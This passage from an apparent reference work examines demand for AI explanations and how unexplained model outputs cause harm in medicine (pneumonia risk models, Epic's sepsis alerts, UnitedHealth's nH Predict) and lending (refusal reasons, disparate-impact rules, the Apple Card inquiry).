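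The researchers then asked another 112 participants to choose, using a slider, between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they leaned further when the stakes were high. These participants would presumably have said that an explanation matters most for serious decisions, yet they were most willing to give it up for those decisions.

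Both can be true if people mainly want serious decisions to be right. They would then value an explanation as a way to check a decision, and value accuracy even more because it gets them the right outcome directly. On this reading, people treat explanations as one safeguard among several and would give them up for a better one.

The effect of stakes on this choice was small, though. In the experiment with 112 people, high stakes moved the slider by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,344 people, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The shift fell to 0.06, which they call extremely small, but participants still preferred accuracy.

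The instructions also defined an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes, and Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the word "mistakes" might have inflated the value people put on accuracy. One end of the slider represented an AI that was not at all accurate, which would be useless however explainable it was. And people don't always have to choose between accuracy and explainability, because a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one for some tasks.

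Nussberger and colleagues borrow the term "intellectual debt" from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain for answers that people accept without understanding why they work. For example, a doctor can prescribe an effective drug whose mechanism nobody knows, but nobody can then predict how it will interact with other drugs. The researchers are uneasy because their participants were most willing to accept such answers where unintended consequences would do the most damage.

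All seven studies measured attitudes. No participant had to make a decision or gave up time or money to see an explanation, and Nussberger and colleagues say that they did not study actual choices. In an exploratory experiment, they found no difference between people who took the perspective of an affected patient and people who took the perspective of the person responsible for the decision. That result may not hold if the person responsible stands to gain from one of the options.

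### When the decider is paid on the outcome

Chan (2026) tested this with real loans in *Preference for Explainable AI*. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided who would get $10,000, with the help of an AI that predicted who would default. In the main experiment, as described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one classified by the AI as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could look at the AI's prediction, and many could also choose whether to see an explanation of how the model had reached it.

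Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), set a target of 2,500 participants for this part of the study. Under the plan, participants could approve one or both of two $10,000 loans, whereas the institute describes a single loan that participants allocated between the borrowers. The plan also specified that a participant's choice would take effect only if the researchers randomly drew that response, so each participant would have a small but real chance of deciding a stranger's loan.

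According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, Chan paid one group of participants a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the other $1.00 if the loan was repaid. The second group, like the lender, therefore gained from repayment.

About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than those on a fixed bonus to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem reports that their rate of avoiding the explanation was 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, higher, which implies rates of about 45% on the fixed bonus and 54% on the repayment bonus. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports a gap of about 10 points for a version that drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness.

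Participants with money at stake were avoiding one piece of news, that the AI had marked a borrower down for being non-White or female. To test whether they simply didn't want to spend time reading, Chan changed what the explanation might reveal. One planned version replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone number was odd or even. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced demographic ones. It also shrank when Chan framed the explanation as purely financial.

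They had a reason to avoid that news, because people who saw it often acted on it. Altiorem reports that participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards an equal allocation when the explanation revealed that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk rating. For someone on the repayment bonus, moving lowered the chance of earning the dollar. A participant who never looked at the explanation could follow the AI and keep the better odds without having to think of it as discrimination. Chan describes the pattern as consistent with willful ignorance.

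Chan changed only what the participants could gain from their decisions, by at most a dollar, while the borrowers always had $10,000 at stake. Altiorem's summary, that higher stakes reduce the demand for transparency, therefore applies only to the decider's stakes. The experiment didn't test whether loan officers would look harder at the reasons if a refusal would do the borrower more harm. It suggests that they might not look at all if the reasons threaten their own pay, even when the borrower has thousands of times as much to lose.

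The result might not apply directly to a bank. The participants came from an online research platform and had no supervisor, no training and no career to protect. A professional who ignores evidence of discrimination could lose her job. That risk might make her look at the evidence, or it might make her prefer to have no record of having looked. The two groups' bonuses differed in size as well as in whether they depended on repayment, but the difference in size would not explain why the gap closed when the demographic details were removed.

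Other people disapproved of the avoidance. In a further part of the study, participants could pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus. They penalized people with the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation 13.3% of their earnings, and Altiorem says the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias. People evidently think a loan officer should check for bias, including some who might not check themselves.

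### When a wrong answer costs the decider money

Chan's loan officers could profit from following the AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied the opposite case, in which following the AI usually cost people money. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort.

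In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a second experiment, which replaced the live AI with recorded answers, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added money. Some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

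| Experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once, at the start | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder of the payment rule at every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Same reminders, and AI answer appears unasked | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Money made people a little more cautious. The effect was too small to distinguish from chance when the researchers mentioned the payment rule once, but it was clearer when they repeated it. Participants also asked for the AI's advice less often. In the experiment with reminders, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. With the AI available, their accuracy in that experiment rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign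 of this in any of the three experiments.

The AI still had a far larger effect than the money. With these payments, it makes sense to answer only if you are more than 50% sure. In the experiment with reminders, people with access to the AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got about 76% wrong. At $0.10 per answer, they lost roughly 36 cents over the six questions. People without the AI got 27% right and declined 41%, so they lost only about 3 cents. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI users with no money at stake rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without the AI.

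Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people would withhold an answer, not whether they would ask the AI for its reasons. The two are related, since someone who already feels sure has little motive to ask. But the experiment didn't measure how many participants would have opened an explanation, or whether a reward makes people engage with explanations. The stakes were also tiny, with at most 60 cents to win or lose. The researchers say that larger stakes, or an AI that is usually right, might produce different results.

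Financial incentives made people rely more on the AI in Chan's experiment and less in this one, most likely because the participants had different things to fear. Chan's loan officers could expect the prediction to help them earn their bonus, while the explanation could only put it at risk. The film participants would lose money each time they trusted a wrong answer, so they had reason to doubt the advice. When people have more at stake themselves, they seem to be more careful about whatever threatens them.

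### Wanting, seeking and needing

"Demand" for explanations can mean wanting, seeking or needing them. People want an explanation if they think it would be good to have one. They seek one if they give up time, money or peace of mind to get it. They need one if it would help them catch an error or get a wrong decision changed, whether or not they realise this.

Job applicants want explanations, but most would pay little or nothing for them. Olckers and colleagues surveyed people who had recently applied for work through an Australian jobs website. They found that 71% had received no explanation for a rejection, and most of those who described how this felt were frustrated, disappointed or worse. About four in ten said they wouldn't apply to the same employer again. Yet when asked how much they would pay for their ideal explanation, 44% said they would pay nothing, and only a quarter would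 pay more than 20 Australian dollars.

The applicants' comments suggest that they valued explanations more than their low willingness to pay would imply. Many felt that the employer already owed them an explanation in return for the work they had put into applying, and one called the idea of paying for it "idiotic". Others pointed out that unemployed people have no money to spare. Willingness to pay is therefore a poor measure of what people want when they believe they are entitled to it. The survey probably overstates the strength of feeling, though, because only 141 of the nearly 13,000 people who received the invitation completed it, and the angriest applicants had the most reason to do so.

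If the applicants could have only one kind of information, 39% would choose how their profile would need to change, 26% the main factors the employer used to tell applicants apart, and 24% the characteristics of the people who succeeded. Several asked for the truth, apparently because they suspected that the standard phrases in rejection letters hid the real reason.

A second experiment by Chan found the reverse problem, in which people failed to value an explanation they needed. Participants predicted whether a borrower would repay. An AI had labelled the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had led to the label. They were then told for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

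After learning this, participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before, perhaps because they felt that they now knew enough about the borrower. But the news should have made the explanation more valuable, because only from it could a participant learn whether the gap had caused the high-risk label. If it had, the label rested on a misunderstanding and she could discount it; otherwise, the label still stood. When Chan walked participants through this reasoning, their offers rose by 23.7% instead.

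Doctors and loan officers often know things about a patient or an applicant that the system doesn't. They could use an explanation to check whether what they know undermines the output. If they respond as Chan's participants did, they will be least inclined to look at an explanation when it would help them most.

How often people open explanations is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone needs them. A bank might remove the explanations from its loan officers' screens because the officers ignore them. That would be reasonable if the officers had looked at them and learned nothing useful. But the officers may have ignored them to protect a bonus, or because they didn't realise that the reasons were relevant to something they knew. The applicants, who have the most to lose from a wrong refusal, can't open the explanations at all.

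## What goes wrong in medicine when an output is acted on without its reasons?

Patients seldom see the outputs that hospitals and insurers use to make decisions about them, let alone the reasons for those outputs. A doctor, nurse or claims reviewer acts on the output, and the patient suffers if it is wrong. Whether reasons would have prevented the harm depends on who would have read them and what kind of mistake the software made.

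### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The software estimated each patient's risk of death. Doctors would admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which would save money and spare them the dangers of a hospital stay.

Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each factor. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

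The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died.

Suppose 15 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, but intensive care reduces this to 5. If 11 in 100 other patients die, asthma looks protective, because the records contain hardly any asthma patients who stayed at home. A model trained on these records correctly estimates the risk for patients who get the usual treatment, but the admitting doctor needs to know the risk for a patient who doesn't get it. A doctor who sent asthma patients home because of their low risk scores would take away the treatment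 that had made the scores low.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project never tried its neural networks on patients. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew how to correct it, but had no way of finding other patterns like it. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

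The asthma case is therefore a near miss, and nobody looked inside the networks to confirm what they had learned. It is still a strong argument for explanations, because ordinary testing would not have caught the error, and someone with medical knowledge had to see the rule. Developers test a model on records they held back from training, and those records reflected the same intensive care, so a model that correctly rated asthma patients as high-risk would have looked less accurate. A trial that sent some of these patients home at random would have exposed the problem but would have been unethical.

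Caruana and colleagues also showed that a readable model could be just as accurate. Their model adds up risk scores for each factor and for ten pairs of factors, and each set of scores can be shown on a graph. On 4,352 test patients, it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a more opaque method. It too learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor can see this on the asthma graph and delete or redraw that graph.

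This depends on the doctor recognising which graphs are wrong. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would investigate before changing the model. Doctors might not notice a distortion that matched their expectations. Deleting the asthma graph may not be enough, since wheezing is another of the model's 46 inputs and could carry some of the same information.

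In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is a good model for health insurers, who presumably want to predict outcomes under usual care. It needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose treatment. A hospital can't determine from an accuracy score which of these two uses a model is fit for.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Clinicians' own actions also distorted a tool that hospitals did use. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. It scored every patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when a score reached a threshold. The first version was a form of logistic regression, so the main obstacle to understanding it was that it was proprietary, not that it was complex.

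Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It flagged 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed 1,709. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

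A hospital may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing sepsis, as the earlier threshold calculation showed. Here it would have had the false alarms and still missed two-thirds of the cases. Even the 843 cases that were caught overstate the benefit, because clinicians had already treated most of those patients promptly. Only 183 of them, or one for every 38 patients flagged, had not received timely antibiotics.

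The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is little help with the cases they overlook. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition.

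A later University of Michigan study supports this explanation. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the model's accuracy fell to 62% when the researchers used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to guesswork, when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Epic responded that other organisations had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

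Epic had objected to the 2021 study as well, telling Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning hospitals need to do before deploying the model. This is a fair objection to the 33% figure, because a lower threshold would have caught more cases. But it would also have caused more false alarms, and changing the threshold can't improve the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients.

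An explanation on the nurse's screen would have done little for the 1,709 patients the model missed, because explanations normally come with alerts and these patients never triggered one. It might have helped her dismiss some false alarms. The hospitals that bought the model would have benefited more from seeing how it worked. Antibiotics were among its inputs, and a clinician who knew that could have asked whether its scores just reflected what doctors already suspected. The researchers exposed the failure by checking scores against outcomes, without using the model's formula.

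Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, so it is harder to follow than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new version still did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version at the Tufts hospitals near Boston without adapting it to local patients.

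| | Version 1, Michigan | Version 2, four health systems | Version 2, Tufts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, one result per hospital visit | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 62% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13–26% | 14.5% |

The Michigan study defined sepsis differently from the other two, so the first column is only roughly comparable. The new version still misses about four in ten cases at these thresholds. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

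These figures count each visit once, but staff receive alerts hour by hour. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by visit makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis typically left within hours, so the software had less time to raise a false alarm.

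Hospitals often mute repeat alerts so that staff aren't overwhelmed, and Wong and colleagues' 2026 study recommends this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They think an early false alarm can mute a later, correct alert. A nurse would then see neither the later alert nor any explanation of it.

Clinicians' behaviour still affects the results. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whom nobody treated for sepsis therefore couldn't count as a missed case, and an alert could appear correct partly because it had prompted those orders. The study wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

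### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

An insurer that refuses to pay can also deprive a patient of care. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The plans cover post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after an operation, but they can deny coverage in advance or stop paying partway through, leaving the patient to pay or go without.

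Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an account by a critic of the industry, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other customers sued in November 2023.

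A complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. The program estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. The complaint says UnitedHealth required employees to follow the estimate under threat of dismissal, regardless of what the treating doctor recommended. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. If these accounts are accurate, the tool was in effect making decisions it was officially meant only to support.

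In court, UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors, not AI, make the decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). No court has yet decided which account is true.

In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two concern the insurance contract, including the duty to carry it out in good faith. UnitedHealth stated in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians decide on coverage, so the case now depends largely on whether people or software made the decisions. The same question arose over SCHUFA's credit scores.

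The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four-stage appeals process before suing. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage so that no case could reach a court. The judge had to assume at that point in the case that these allegations were true.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The court refused the plaintiffs' requests for records of the tool's financial benefits and of employee incentives (National Law Review, *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims*, 2026). It then moved the deadlines for evidence and for the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of all affected customers (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota,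 *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

If the allegations are true, reasons would have helped the Lokken family up to a point. If they had known that the 19 days came from an average of similar patients, they could have pointed out how Lokken differed. But his doctor's recommendation already contained that information, and the complaint says employees had to ignore it, so the family needed someone with the authority to overrule the estimate.

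### What a 90% reversal rate can show

The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. These figures don't support the claim, made in social media posts, that the software has a 90% error rate.

If patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials and win 180 of those 200 appeals, the reversal rate is 90%. That rate alone doesn't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of them were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

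To narrow the range, we need to know how much likelier people are to appeal when the denial is wrong. Call this ratio k, and let e be the share of all denials that are wrong. If appeals reverse the wrong denials and uphold the right ones, then

share reversed / share upheld = k × e / (1 − e)

When 90% of appealed denials are reversed, the error rate among all denials depends on who appeals. If wrongly denied patients are no more likely to appeal than other denied patients, the error rate is 90%. If they are 9 times as likely, it is 50%, and if they are 171 times as likely, it is only 5%. People with strong cases probably do appeal more often, which would put the error rate below 90%, but some of the patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, which would narrow that gap in appeal rates.

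A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The patient may have sent in new records, or the insurer may have decided that the claim wasn't worth contesting. Even a reliable error rate for denials would not be nH Predict's error rate, because it would leave out every case the insurer approved and count denials in which the software may have played no part.

Federal figures give a firmer minimum. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. At least 17% of all denials were therefore reversed, nearly a hundred times the minimum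 in the lawsuit's figures. Where naviHealth had processed the request, insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials.

These numbers concern admission, while Lokken lost coverage during his stay, and they don't separate decisions made with software from those made without it. High reversal rates also aren't universal, as HHS OIG found that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. To find the true error rate, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all denials, appealed or not.

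### Rules on who may refuse care

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which technology companies use AI to screen requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any refusal. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they gain when they turn down a treatment, much like the participants in Chan's experiment whose bonus depended on repayment. They therefore have little reason to look for evidence that a refusal was wrong.

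Some states restrict how insurers use AI. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision that care isn't medically necessary, and has prohibited insurers' software from relying only on data about groups of patients. The second rule addresses the main complaint about nH Predict, but it probably wouldn't have protected Lokken even if he had lived in California. The federal law that defeated most of his estate's claims also overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans.

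Since 2024, Medicare has told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but they can't end that care based on the prediction alone. They must consider the individual patient's condition. This requirement helps the patient more than an explanation of how the algorithm reached its prediction, provided the reviewer is free to disagree with the prediction.

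### Chatbots that advise patients

A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no clinician to check the answer. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. They gave it 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 versions, and compared its advice on how urgently to seek care with doctors' judgments. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in some cases of a dangerous diabetes complication, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. It did worst on the most and least urgent cases, so its average accuracy would make it look safer than it is.

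People can also get poor results from a model that performs well on its own. In a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, Bean and colleagues gave participants medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out details that the models needed. Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, but they too depend on what a patient thinks to mention.

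Chatbots give reasons to anyone who asks, but those reasons may not make critical decisions safer. If a chatbot says a patient's symptoms suggest indigestion, a doctor may notice that nobody has asked about pain in the left arm. The patient is much less likely to notice, and a fluent explanation may persuade them to stay at home.

### The FDA's test for decision support

US law makes a clinician's ability to check the reasons part of the test for whether software needs regulation. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device, which puts it outside the FDA's oversight. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

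- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

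The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The fourth is hard to meet when a decision is critical and urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, however clearly the software presents it. A tool that suggests drugs for a patient's high blood pressure and cites the guideline could qualify, but a sepsis alert that calls for action within minutes probably could not. A chatbot for patients fails the third condition, although it may be outside the FDA's oversight for another reason, such as offering only general wellness advice.

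When there is more time, the fourth condition requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis for the output, even if clinicians don't do so or miss mistakes when they try.

The exemption also means that software can avoid the FDA's review of its accuracy if it explains its recommendations well. Explanations might have been a sufficient safeguard for the pneumonia model, since a doctor who read that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk would probably have objected. But a tool could explain every recommendation clearly and still, like the first version of Epic's model, miss two-thirds of the patients who need attention. A clinician could review the basis of every recommendation without discovering the missed patients, and the FDA would have had no occasion to check for them.

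## How do unexplained outputs cause losses in lending and trading?

A wrong output in finance can hurt the firm that relies on it or the firm's customer, and the loss can occur within seconds or build up over years. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant usually loses the most and may never learn of the mistake. A faulty trading system loses money for the firm that runs it, sometimes before its staff can work out what is happening. A company that buys houses based on its own price forecasts also loses its own money when those forecasts are wrong, but it has months to notice the error.

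### From application to refusal

Some of the data used in a credit score comes from the applicant's form, and much of the rest comes from her credit report, a record of her debts and repayments kept by a company called a credit bureau. If her score falls below the lender's cut-off, she sees only the refusal.

Suppose a credit bureau has confused a loan applicant with a stranger of the same name who left a debt unpaid. The model lowers her score, as it should for someone with that debt. Testing the model won't reveal the problem, because one bad file among thousands hardly affects its accuracy. An explanation on the loan officer's screen probably won't either, since an unpaid debt looks like a good reason to refuse. The applicant would recognise the mistake at once, but only if the lender tells her that the debt counted against her.

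In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, about one in five of 1,001 participants had a mistake corrected in at least one of their credit reports. The corrections moved about one in 20 participants into a better risk category.

Giving applicants reasons is less helpful for detecting a proxy, an input that stands in for a trait the lender is not allowed to use. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, marital status and several other traits. A model that never receives an applicant's sex might still lower scores for gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have had children. The lender could truthfully tell a woman that her employment history counted against her, but she would have no way of knowing that it had the same effect on thousands of other women. Somebody would have to compare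 the results for men and women to find that out.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either state its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to the bureau's name and a free copy of the report, where she would find the stranger's debt.

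The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that lenders give no more than four reasons for denying credit. These must be the factors the lender actually used, even if the applicant won't see how they relate to her credit, such as the age of her car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt her, so she learns the main factors but not what change would have reversed the decision.

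Even the main factors depend on the comparison the lender makes. Under the commentary, a lender using a scoring system can choose them by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed or with all applicants. The invented lender from earlier in this reference refused a woman who scored 50 when she needed 60. The averages below are also invented.

| Factor | Points she lost | Average loss, people who just passed | Average loss, all applicants |
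|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Short credit history | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Modest income | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's biggest shortfall is credit history, at 9 points, followed by missed payments, at 5. Her income is better than theirs, so the letter wouldn't mention it. Compared with all applicants, her biggest shortfall by far is missed payments, at 20 points, and the letter would also list income. Both letters would be accurate, but she would try to fix different things depending on which one she received.

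A machine-learned model may have no column of points to compare. Lenders can instead use software that estimates how much each input contributed to the score. They sort the inputs into groups, attach a standard phrase, or reason code, to each group, and send the applicant the codes for the groups that lowered the score most. Both the estimates and the grouping can be wrong. Suppose six measures of recent borrowing each lower an applicant's score by 4 points, and four unrelated factors each lower it by 5. If the lender ranks inputs one by one, its four reasons will omit recent borrowing, which lowered the score by 24 points, while the four listed factors together lowered it by 20.

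A code can also miss the cause of a refusal when that cause isn't in the applicant's file. If the invented lender raises its cut-off from 60 to 65, someone who scores 62 goes from approval to refusal although nothing about him has changed. His letter will still list his weakest factors. He might spend months improving them without learning that the lender had become more cautious and that a competitor might have accepted him.

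### Which US rules still apply to complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of Regulation B, addressed lenders that based refusals on complex algorithms they couldn't explain. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, a lender could not excuse a failure to comply on the grounds that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand.

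The CFPB withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK, another law firm, reports that the bureau withdrew several items on refusal notices for AI and complex credit models. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), counts 67 withdrawn documents and explains how lawyers can keep using them in court. The withdrawal didn't change ECOA or Regulation B, so a lender with an opaque model still owes a refused applicant specific reasons. But the bureau no longer offers a published interpretation that rules out a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving them.

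The rules on proxies changed more. Regulation B used to refer to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the test. Under the rule, in effect since July 21, ECOA doesn't recognise this kind of liability, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

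NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Deliberate use of a proxy remains unlawful, but a complex model can pick one up without anyone intending it, and lenders now have less legal reason to check. Applicants can't find these proxies themselves by reading their refusal letters.

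### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter about the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issued with Apple. Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Other customers made similar complaints. Hansson accused the companies of leaving credit decisions to a "black box".

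New York's Department of Financial Services reported the results of its investigation in March 2021. According to Banking Dive, the department analysed data on roughly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. It found no unlawful discrimination and called the bank's decisions "explainable", which means that Goldman could understand the system even though it was opaque to customers like Hansson.

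The department's head, Linda Lacewell, suggested that some of the confusion arose because people who use only a spouse's accounts may wrongly believe they have the same credit profile as the spouse. If Goldman had told such a customer that she had little credit history of her own, she might have found her low limit less suspicious. But Regulation B generally doesn't require a bank to give reasons when a customer accepts a card with a lower limit than she wanted, because the bank hasn't refused her. Approved customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal their terms, a policy the companies changed after the investigation began.

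The evidence that cleared Goldman came from comparing large numbers of applicants. Reasons alone would not have cleared it, because a bank that did discriminate could have given the same reasons.

That comparison covers people with similar credit records but doesn't account for how they got those records. Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021) notes that the department also found systemic problems in credit reporting that can influence a person's credit history. If those problems leave women with thinner records, women could get lower credit limits on average even when the bank treats similar records alike.

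The card later cost Goldman Sachs and Apple money for other reasons. In October 2024, they agreed to pay more than $89 million after the CFPB accused them of mishandling disputes and misleading customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024).

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

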